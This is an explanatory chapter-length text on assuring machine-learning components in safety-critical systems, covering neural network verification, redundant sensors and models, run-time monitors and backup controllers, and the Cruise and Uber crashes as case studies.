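The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small networks, each with 300 artificial neurons. Each network's five inputs describe the encounter, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and four turns, and the system issues the advice with the lowest score. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score when the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that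 could check such properties on networks ten times larger than earlier methods could handle.

Proving properties of these networks is difficult because a solver may have to consider two cases for every neuron. Each neuron computes a weighted sum *z* and outputs max(0, *z*), which is zero for negative sums and *z* for positive ones. The network is simple to analyse in either case, but as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For 300 neurons it can reach 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

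Current tools avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, and the output max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Each of the two neurons has a value between 0 and 1, so adding their upper bounds gives an output of at most 2. If the property requires an output below 1.5, this bound is too loose to prove it. The tool then splits the region at x = 0. On each side one neuron is always zero, so the output is at most 1, which proves the property. This method, called branch and bound, finishes quickly if a few splits are enough, but a difficult network may need millions.

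Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The ACAS Xu problems originally took from seconds to days to solve, and the competition now allows less than two minutes for each. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

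The success rate is weak evidence about real perception systems, because people propose problems that the tools have some chance of solving. One network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems change only a single pixel. The object detector is a cut-down version of a well-known design and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Based on the 2023 competition, the National Academies committee judged in 2025 that verification was orders of magnitude behind the best perception models. Tools have improved since that competition, but these problems suggest that the gap is still wide.

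Making a network easier to verify can also reduce its accuracy. For one set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen trained networks so that tools could prove their answers stable. One network classified 83.5 percent of small photographs of ten kinds of object correctly. For 66.0 percent of the photographs, the tool could also prove that the answer stayed right if every pixel changed by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels. A network trained for changes of up to 8 levels was right on 57.2 percent and provably stable on 35.5 percent. Ordinary networks classify about 99 percent of these photographs correctly, but without any such proof.

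The verification tools contain mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. The organisers of VNN-COMP found in 2025 that some inputs violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. A developer who relies on a proof therefore has to trust the tool and check that the proof holds for the arithmetic of the vehicle's computer. A partial remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

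### Why nobody can prove that a detector finds pedestrians

The ACAS Xu properties can be specified because the inputs are physical quantities. "Close, directly ahead and approaching" translates into ranges of distance, angle and speed. The corresponding property for a pedestrian detector would be that f(x) = "pedestrian" for every image *x* that contains a pedestrian. Checking it requires a formula for the set of such images, and nobody has one.

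Researchers can prove that a model's answer does not change within a very small region around a particular image that a person has already labelled. If a pedestrian moves one pixel to the left, many pixels along the outline change by far more than 2 brightness levels, so the new image is outside the region. Another set of competition problems covers camera movements in a room, some of only a hundredth of a millimetre. These proofs help against an attacker who makes tiny changes to an image. The National Academies committee observes that changes in the weather usually matter more for safety and often cannot be described as simple changes to pixels.

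One possible way round this is to have a second network generate the images. In one set of competition problems, a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera is connected to an image generator with four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The property then concerns four numbers instead of thousands of pixels, and a tool can check it for every combination within the stated ranges. The proof covers only images the generator can produce, so, like results from the simulator, it applies to a real taxiway only to the extent that those images resemble what the camera would see there.

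### Bounding behaviour between training points

Dietterich proposes a check that needs no definition of a pedestrian. It takes two neighbouring training examples, x₁ and x₂, and compares the network with a straight line between its answers to them:

gap = max over α from 0 to 1 of | f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] |

Suppose a radar-based detector reports a pedestrian when its score is above 0.5, and it scores the same object 0.9 at 20 metres and 0.8 at 30 metres. If a tool proves that the score between those distances can drop at most 0.05 below the lower of the two, the score never falls below 0.75 there, so the detector has no blind spot in that range. A test at 25 metres could miss a blind spot at 24 metres. Where the possible drop is large, developers know to collect more data.

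The check assumes that the answers at both ends are right. It also works better for physical measurements than for images. The midpoint between two distances is another distance, but averaging two photographs pixel by pixel produces a double exposure with two faint pedestrians. A camera will rarely produce such an image, and good behaviour on it is weak evidence of how the model will handle a real pedestrian at 25 metres. Dietterich also warns that the methods for calculating the gap may not scale to large networks. The proposal is therefore most promising for components with a few physical inputs, while developers of camera-based detectors still depend mainly on tests.

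## Layers of protection around an imperfect component

Camera-based detectors make errors far more often than once in a billion hours, and testing could not confirm such a low rate even if a detector achieved it. Designers therefore have to expect errors and keep them from hurting anyone. The textbook chapter *Safety* suggests deliberately feeding wrong predictions into a running system, so that its engineers have to make sure it can handle them safely.

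### The order of preference

Safety engineers usually prefer some kinds of safeguard to others. The table applies their order of preference to pedestrians near the driverless shuttle.

| Preference | Safeguard | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the hazard | Fence off the shuttle's lane | Someone climbs the fence |
| 2 | Restrict use | Drive at 15 km/h instead of 30 | Someone steps out very close to the shuttle |
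| 3 | Add engineered protection | Let a radar trigger the brakes | The radar misses a person |
| 4 | Rely on people | Put an attendant on board with a stop button | The attendant looks away |

The protections are ordered by how much has to go right for each one to work. A fence works without detecting anything. The radar has to work every time, and the attendant has to notice the danger, decide what to do and press the button in time.

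Restricting the shuttle's speed greatly shortens its stopping distance. If the shuttle takes half a second to respond and then slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 11.1 metres to stop from 30 km/h but only 3.8 metres from 15 km/h. As with the taxiing aircraft, a lower speed also lets the camera take more pictures over the same distance.

Varshney groups safeguards differently and does not rank them. The four categories are inherently safe design, safety reserves, designs that fail safely, and procedures such as training and warnings. An airship without hydrogen is an example of inherently safe design, since it needs no equipment to stop the gas from igniting. Public streets rarely allow such a simple solution because nobody can fence off every pavement. Self-driving cars therefore depend heavily on engineered protection and people.

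### Several sensors and several models

Engineers often add protection by including a second way to detect the same danger. A camera needs light from its surroundings, but radar emits radio waves and lidar emits laser pulses, so darkness affects only the camera. In a simple design, each sensor has its own detector, and a short program combines the detectors' outputs.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three rules for combining the outputs of several object detectors. The program can accept an object if any detector reports it, if at least half of them do, or only if all of them do. Suppose each detector misses one of every 1,000 pedestrians and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 empty scenes, and the errors are independent.

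| Design | Pedestrians missed per million | False alarms per million empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two detectors, brake if either reports a pedestrian | 1 | 2,000 |
| Two detectors, brake only if both do | 2,000 | 1 |
| Three detectors, brake if at least two do | 3 | 3 |

With two detectors, designers have to choose between fewer misses and fewer false alarms. SMIRK's developers faced the same choice with their anomaly detector. A third detector can reduce both kinds of error.

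No rule for combining detectors' outputs can recover an object that every detector misses. In Nagao and Machida's example, two detectors process a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. A combining rule therefore gets two of the three objects right at best and one at worst.

### When both channels fail together

The small numbers in the table depend on independence. If two channels each miss one case in 1,000, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same case is

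0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as a parked van that hides the pedestrian. This is a common-cause failure. The chance that both channels miss becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

or about 51 in a million. The shared cause accounts for 50 of these, so making the other 95 percent of misses rarer would hardly help.

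Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often neural networks fail on the same inputs. They trained networks to classify small pictures, and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting values. Even between the most diverse networks, the correlation of errors was close to 0.60, where 0 means that the errors are independent and 1 means that the networks always fail together. If two channels each miss with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, then

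P(both miss) = p² + r · p · (1 − p)

With *p* at one in 1,000 and *r* at 0.6, about 600 cases in a million get past both channels. The second channel catches only 40 percent of the cases the first one misses.

| How the channels fail | Both miss, per million cases | Share of the expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 100% |
| 5 percent of misses have a shared cause | 51 | 95% |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 600 | 40% |

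The last column adapts "redundancy effectiveness", a measure from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). It compares the actual improvement with the improvement expected if failures were independent. The measure can make a design look better than it is, because a design that achieves 95 percent of the expected improvement still has 51 times as many joint misses as an independent pair.

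The 0.6 figure comes from academic image sets on which networks make errors much more often than once in 1,000, so it is not an estimate for the sensors on a car. It does show that training networks separately is not enough to make them independent. Gottschalk and colleagues also retrained groups of up to five networks to make their errors less alike. This could bring the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. To imitate different sensors, they gave the networks different views of three-dimensional digits. This worked better, although the errors remained correlated. The result is modest evidence for pairing a camera with a radar instead of running two models on one camera.

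Conventional software has the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) attributes joint failures partly to ambiguities in a shared specification and partly to programmers' shared training and reference materials. Two networks share similar influences if their developers trained them on pictures of the same streets with the same labelling rules. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) puts the average gain from diverse conventional programs at one or two orders of magnitude. For a channel that misses one case in 1,000, that would leave 10 to 100 joint misses per million. Redundancy is worth having, but engineers should not multiply the two failure rates in a safety argument without evidence that the failures are independent.

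Independent channels would also need much less testing. Testers need about three million trials without a failure to show that a pair of channels fails less than once in a million trials. If the channels were independent, about 3,700 failure-free trials of each would be enough. But as Butler and Finelli pointed out for software, confirming independence takes about as much testing as measuring the whole system.

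### A simple checker for a complex planner

Redundant channels do the same job twice, whereas a checker does an easier job than the component it checks. Suppose a learned planner proposes a path for the shuttle. Several times a second, the checker

1. measures the distance *d* to the nearest object on that path
2. calculates the stopping distance from the speed *v*, the response time *t* and the braking rate *a*, as v · t + v²/(2a)
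3. accepts the path if *d* is larger than the stopping distance, and otherwise rejects it and brakes

At 30 km/h the stopping distance is 11.1 metres, so the checker rejects any path with an object 10 metres ahead. It does not have to classify the object as a child or a litter bin. Engineers can read and test the checker's few lines of code thoroughly, which they cannot do with the planner.

The checker needs to detect that something is there. If it relies on the planner's camera network, it will miss any pedestrian the network misses, so it should get its distances from lidar or radar. It may also brake needlessly for a drifting plastic bag. People who step onto the path from the side are harder to handle because the checker has to assume how fast they can move.

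In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2020 presentation from the aerospace company Collins, the engineer Darren Cofer asks whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the learned component. They clearly can be for stopping distances, but a checker that had to judge whether it was wise to overtake a parked van would need much of the planner's ability to interpret traffic.

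### A backup controller

An aircraft cannot simply stop in mid-air, so rejecting a command is not enough. Engineers can add a backup controller to take over. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) builds on an established design called Simplex. An unverified advanced controller normally flies the aircraft. Before carrying out a command, the system checks whether the backup could still recover afterwards. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

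The backup has to take over while it can still pull the aircraft up, before a crash is obviously imminent. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second, the backup needs 300 metres of height to pull up, and the system checks ten times a second. The aircraft loses 10 metres between checks, so the backup has to take over if the aircraft would be below 300 metres at the next check.

The classic design requires engineers to verify the backup in advance. Mehmood and colleagues proved that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture still prevented collisions.

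A safety net of this type already exists for human pilots. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which contains no machine learning and takes control when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. According to the paper, such run-time assurance is the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term.

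Cofer's team applied the idea to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway or taxiway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line. Three conventional monitors estimate the same distance, using satellite positioning, edge detection in images, and measurements of acceleration. Software selects the most trustworthy of the three and issues one of three commands:

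- "normal", which leaves the network in charge
- "slow", which shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate
- "halt", which stops the aircraft before it leaves the pavement

The team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The design can therefore work with a bad network, but a few demonstrations are not enough to estimate its failure rate.

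The three monitors are also not fully independent. The image-based estimate can reset the satellite-based position, and the acceleration-based monitor starts from the better of those two estimates. An undetected error in the image-based estimate could therefore spread to both of the others.

Designers can add further layers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed one. A run-time assurance system would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Automatic limits would restrict how the aircraft could fly, and a safety pilot on board could take control at any time.

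### Falling back to a safe state

Some systems have a state in which they can do little harm. The blade machine, for example, can stop its blade. When a diagnostic model cannot make a reliable prediction, it can output a warning instead of a diagnosis, and a person then examines the case. Varshney calls this the reject option.

The medical device IDx-DR uses several of these safeguards. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018 for use without a specialist. It is intended only for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. If the photographs are too poor, the device gives no result, and staff retake them or refer the patient to an eye specialist. The device also refers patients when it detects more than mild disease. Patients with a negative result should be tested again a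 year later.

In 2018, Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the device, and colleagues published a trial that enrolled 900 people. The device detected 87 percent of patients with more than mild disease and missed the other 13 in 100. If the errors in a second test a year later were independent of those in the first, the two tests together would miss about 2 in 100. But the model may miss the same unusual retina again unless the disease has become easier to see, so the true figure could be as high as 13. The fallback suits this disease, which usually develops slowly enough for a later test or a specialist to help.

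A car's usual fallback is to stop in its lane or at the side of the road. The National Academies committee recommends that the car act cautiously well before it has to stop. If the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should approach more slowly, or turn up its headlights at night. If the object is unfamiliar and looks as if it could move, the car should keep well away from it.

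### Cruise, October 2023: harm from the fallback itself

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked too late and ran over her, then stopped. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which draws on investigation reports that Cruise commissioned, the taxi began to pull over about a twentieth of a second later with the pedestrian trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

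According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its software either pulled the car over or kept it still after each collision. The software misclassified this crash as a side impact, so it pulled the car over as a fallback.

The error had the same cause as the late braking. The taxi's tracking of the pedestrian had become intermittent after the first car hit her, and the taxi's own body partly blocked its lidar's view of her. The fallback relied on the same faulty perception, so one failure defeated both the normal driving system and the safeguard. The taxi stopped because it detected a spinning wheel, not because it had recognised a person. Without that detection, it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

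Cruise had a reason to make its cars pull over, since a stationary car blocks traffic and can obstruct fire engines. Koopman notes that Cruise was already in dispute with the city over such incidents. But a blocked lane is usually much less serious than driving with someone under the car. Cruise employed remote staff who could have checked, but they connected only when the car was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that waiting for their confirmation would have avoided the dragging.

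Cruise updated the software in its supervised test cars so that they would stay still in such a crash. It estimated that the original fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the fault would cause 3 to 27 such collisions over the 271 million miles that Waymo's fleet has driven.

### Uber, March 2018: missing layers

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental self-driving system and an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined each layer of protection in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

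The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, and it detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Diverse sensors did not help because they all fed into the same faulty prediction software.

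| Layer | State at the time of the crash |
|---|---|
| Volvo's automatic emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's system was driving |
| Uber's emergency braking | Suppressed for one second, then withheld because it could no longer prevent the crash |
| Alarm for the operator | Sounded 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Operator | Looking down from about six seconds to one second before impact |
| Second operator | Uber had removed this role in autumn 2017 |
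| Video checks on operators | Infrequent, with no evidence of any for this operator |

Uber had a technical reason for most of these choices. Its radars could interfere with Volvo's, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing commands from two systems. Uber suppressed emergency braking because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. But each choice made safety depend more on the remaining layers, and eventually it depended on one person paying attention.

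When the system first detected the pedestrian, the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. Fairly gentle braking, at less than 2 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in that distance. By the time the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop. Braking at the system's own limit could still have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph if the brakes had acted instantly.

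Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Closed-course tests by Thatcham Research, a British research centre, supported the result. In those tests, the same model of car either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

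After the crash, Uber resolved the radar interference and kept Volvo's braking on. It also stopped suppressing its own emergency braking and put a second operator back in the car.

### People as a layer of protection

The Uber operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

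Individual carelessness is only part of the explanation. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people tend to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. In the previous eleven months, Uber had caught 18 of its operators breaking its phone policy. A company that relies on human supervision should expect such lapses and design for them.

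Even people who respond to an alarm need time to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported in 2017 that 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one. The drivers had no reason to hurry because there was no emergency, but the results still suggest that designs should not count on a particular driver responding within two seconds.

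A clinician usually has more time, but may be too ready to accept the model's answer. In an experiment published by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made some wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
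|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

If the radiologists had judged independently, and the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult, the columns would be about the same. Instead, inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong assessment in 80 percent of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The experiment involved no real patients, and clinicians might take more care when someone's health depends on the answer. But it is good evidence that a safety calculation cannot count a doctor as an independent check if the doctor has seen the model's answer. Hospitals can make the two more independent by having the doctor record an assessment before seeing the model's, though the model may then save less time.

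### Driving with one large model

Many of these safeguards depend on engineers being able to examine what passes between the parts of a driving system. Some developers instead train a single model that turns sensor data into driving commands, which is called end-to-end learning. In early 2024, Tesla announced that one network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving.

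The Uber crash is an argument for this approach. Hand-written rules discarded the pedestrian's earlier movement whenever the system reclassified her. A model trained on the whole task could learn to use that information, and its developers would not have to decide in advance which details the planner needs.

On the other hand, engineers lose a place to set requirements and make checks. If a system never reports pedestrians explicitly, engineers cannot directly measure how many it misses or derive an accuracy target for detecting them. A single unfamiliar scene can also disrupt perception and planning together. Developers can train the model to report the objects it sees, but those reports may not match what determines its driving.

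Some developers combine a large model with separate checks. Nvidia announced in January 2026 that its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end model alongside a conventional driving system, with an evaluator that selects which one to rely on. In December 2025, Waymo described a large model that also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, which the car can use to check a planned path. Tesla's supervised system for private cars requires the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary, so it depends on human supervision, whose weaknesses the Uber crash exposed.

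These are the companies' own descriptions, and they do not show how often the checks catch a dangerous error. The size of the driving model matters less than whether the check has its own source of information. A conventional system with its own radar can stop the car for a pedestrian the large model has missed. A check that relies on the model's list of objects can catch a bad plan, but it cannot detect a pedestrian who is missing from that list.

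## Detecting at run time when a model should not be trusted

A fallback, such as a backup controller or a referral to a specialist, needs a trigger. A run-time monitor can provide one by checking, during operation, whether a component's input or output can be relied on. No monitor has the right answer to compare with, because if it did, it could replace the model. Designers therefore look for signs that the model may be wrong.

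### Four things to check

The table gives examples for the driverless shuttle.

| Check | What would raise an alarm | What the check cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system inside its ODD? | The rain gauge shows more than 5 mm per hour | A pedestrian missed in dry daylight |
| Does the input resemble the training data? | The picture is far blurrier than any training picture | A mistake on an ordinary picture |
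| Is the model confident? | The detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 55% | A confident mistake |
| Is the output physically plausible? | A pedestrian moves 20 metres in a tenth of a second | A missed pedestrian, because an empty road is plausible |

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs and use traffic signs to illustrate three different problems. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD but appears in few training pictures. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that appears in many training pictures. Comparing the input with the training data would not reveal this last problem, because the sign is well represented there.

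An unfamiliar input can be harmless. In an example from the review, a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under black ones, but a novelty detector may still raise an alarm. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who report a detector's accuracy at recognising unfamiliar inputs as a measure of safety.

### Flight tests of an ODD monitor

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes tests by the German Aerospace Center of a model for detecting people on an air taxi's landing site. The model's operational design domain was limited to one airfield, heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical.

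In October 2022, the team flew the camera on a drone twelve times, mostly over mannequins. On some flights they deliberately broke the limits, for instance by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They recorded 6,993 pictures and labelled a random sample of 587.

| | All labelled pictures | Only those inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people the model found | 51% | 87% |
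| Share of its detections that were people | 74% | 96% |

The improvement is large, partly because some flights went far beyond the limits. The result therefore supports having an ODD monitor but is weak evidence on whether 50 metres is a better limit than 60. The model also missed 13 percent of the people inside the ODD, and no ODD monitor could have detected those misses.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a fault. Height, speed and camera angle were inside the ODD, and the pictures had ordinary brightness. But they scored at most 0.01 for visible edges, compared with at least 0.1 for normal pictures. A simple threshold on this score would have caught the fault, although one flight with one kind of blur is limited evidence.

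### Three monitors on a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Mathieu Dario and colleagues, compares monitors on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The test set held 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The model counted as wrong on a picture if it missed the runway, placed it inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there.

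- The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against fixed limits, such as a roll of at most 10 degrees.
- The training-data monitor measured each picture's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied its grey levels are). It rejected pictures with a value that was extreme for the training set.
- The model-behaviour monitor compared numbers from late in the network's calculation with those it had produced during correct detections.

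The table converts the published results to counts per 1,000 pictures, of which the model got 202 wrong. The last column is a calculation added here for comparison.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct answers rejected | Errors caught by rejecting as many pictures at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Training data | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Model behaviour | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
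| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because a combination catches nearly as many errors as the sum of what each monitor catches alone. Together, the three catch 97 errors, about half of the total, while their separate counts add up to 127. This is less impressive in light of the last column, because the three monitors reject 408 pictures in every 1,000, and rejecting that many at random would catch nearly as many errors. Among the pictures they accept, the error rate falls only from 20.2 to 17.7 percent. The model-behaviour monitor is the only one that does much better than chance.

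The ODD monitor helped much less here than in the drone tests because the runway model's error rate was almost the same outside the ODD (22 percent of pictures) as inside it (20 percent). An ODD monitor reduces errors only if the model performs worse outside the ODD. The monitor may still be necessary, since the developer has no evidence that the model is safe outside the ODD.

Dario and colleagues then artificially degraded the same pictures. Three of their 15 variations show how differently the monitors behave. The figures are again per 1,000 pictures.

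| Change to the pictures | Model errors | Caught by training-data monitor | Correct answers it rejected | Caught by model-behaviour monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 |
| Strong fog | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 |
| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 |

The training-data monitor rejected every picture with strong noise, which is reasonable because the model got four out of five of them wrong. In strong fog it rejected 947 pictures, although the model was right about 707. It missed most of the errors that frosted blur caused. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that their monitors reject too many correct answers for use in a safety-critical system. They did not test confidence or plausibility checks.

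### Measuring confidence

Most classifiers give each answer a probability, which people may read as confidence. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 900 of every 1,000 answers given a probability of 90 percent are correct. Neural networks are often overconfident.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction. A network computes a raw score *z* for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Developers divide every score by a number *T* first:

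pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

Suppose "pedestrian" scores 4 and "no pedestrian" scores 0. With *T* = 1, the probability of a pedestrian is 98 percent, and with *T* = 2 it is 88 percent. Developers choose the *T* that best matches confidence to accuracy on held-out data. The National Academies committee notes that choosing *T* takes very little data, and that a system can keep adjusting it during operation if the right answers later become available. For example, a car that predicts another vehicle's path can measure the actual path a few seconds later.

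Calibration is averaged over many inputs, so a calibrated model can still be overconfident in a dangerous scenario. Suppose a model states 90 percent confidence for 1,000 pictures and is right about 850 of 900 taken in daylight but only 50 of 100 taken at dusk. It is calibrated because it is right about 900 pictures in total, but its stated confidence is far too high at dusk. Temperature scaling also doesn't correct any mistakes, because it never changes which answer is the most probable.

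An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately for the same task. If five networks estimate that a pedestrian is 24 to 26 metres away, their agreement suggests that the training data covered the situation well, while estimates from 8 to 40 metres suggest that it did not. But separately trained networks often make the same mistakes, and then their agreement is misleading. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Hodge and colleagues consider both methods inadequate for most safety-critical monitoring during operation. Both can still help during verification or at low integrity levels.

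Monitors can also combine a model's uncertainty with operating conditions such as rain and lighting. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines them into a single score for automated parking. The method is a proof of concept, and many of its probabilities initially come from expert judgement.

### Conformal prediction

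Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a probability of 99 percent, developers could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 999 labelled pictures that played no part in training.
2. Score each picture as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the 990th as the cutoff *q*.
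4. For a new picture, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

If *q* is 0.95, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 5 percent. When the model gives "pedestrian" 90 percent, "cyclist" 7 percent and "litter bin" 3 percent, the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}. A planner can then allow for a cyclist's speed. A set with many labels is a warning that the model's top label may be unreliable.

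The guarantee holds because, if the new picture comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The score therefore has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the set contains the right label. This is true even for a bad model, though its sets will be large.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the 1,000 pictures would be just as likely to arrive in any other order. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose 5 percent of the calibration pictures show dusk, and the sets contain the right label 85 percent of the time at dusk and 99.7 percent otherwise. The average is 99 percent. In winter, if 40 percent of pictures show dusk, it falls to

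0.40 × 85% + 0.60 × 99.7% ≈ 94%

The sets now leave out the right label at about six times the guaranteed rate, and the method's output doesn't show this. Developers can calibrate separately for dusk and daylight, which protects against a change in the proportion of the two but not against a condition missing from the calibration data.

These methods work best when the output is a label or a number. The National Academies committee found no general way to represent and calibrate uncertainty about more complex predictions, such as the shape of a tumour or the paths of everyone around a car.

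### Distance from the training data

A distance-based novelty score measures how far an input lies from the training data. Checking each property separately can miss unusual combinations, so Torens and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of correlations. If *a* and *b* measure how many standard deviations two properties are from their averages, and their correlation is *r*, then

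D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose brighter training pictures usually have more edges, with a correlation of 0.9. A picture 2 standard deviations above average in both properties has a distance of 2.1, while a picture 2 above in brightness but 2 below in edges has a distance of 8.9. Separate limits on brightness and edges would treat the two pictures alike.

Developers then choose a cutoff. Torens and colleagues point out that a lower cutoff filters out more doubtful pictures but leaves the system without a usable answer more often.

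Brightness and edges describe how a picture looks rather than what it shows, so developers usually detect new kinds of objects by measuring distance between the network's internal features instead. Hodge and colleagues report that new objects similar to familiar ones remain hard to detect, since they may share texture or shape.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms if the model is usually right. If a model gets 100 of 10,000 inputs wrong, a monitor that catches 95 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct outputs will raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

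| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is wrong | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Model is right | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The monitor reduces the error rate among accepted outputs from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900. But 495 of the 590 alarms, or 84 percent, are false. A more accurate model would raise this proportion. If the model got only 10 inputs wrong, about 98 percent of alarms would be false. For at least half of the alarms to be real in the original example, the monitor could flag no more than about 1 percent of correct outputs.

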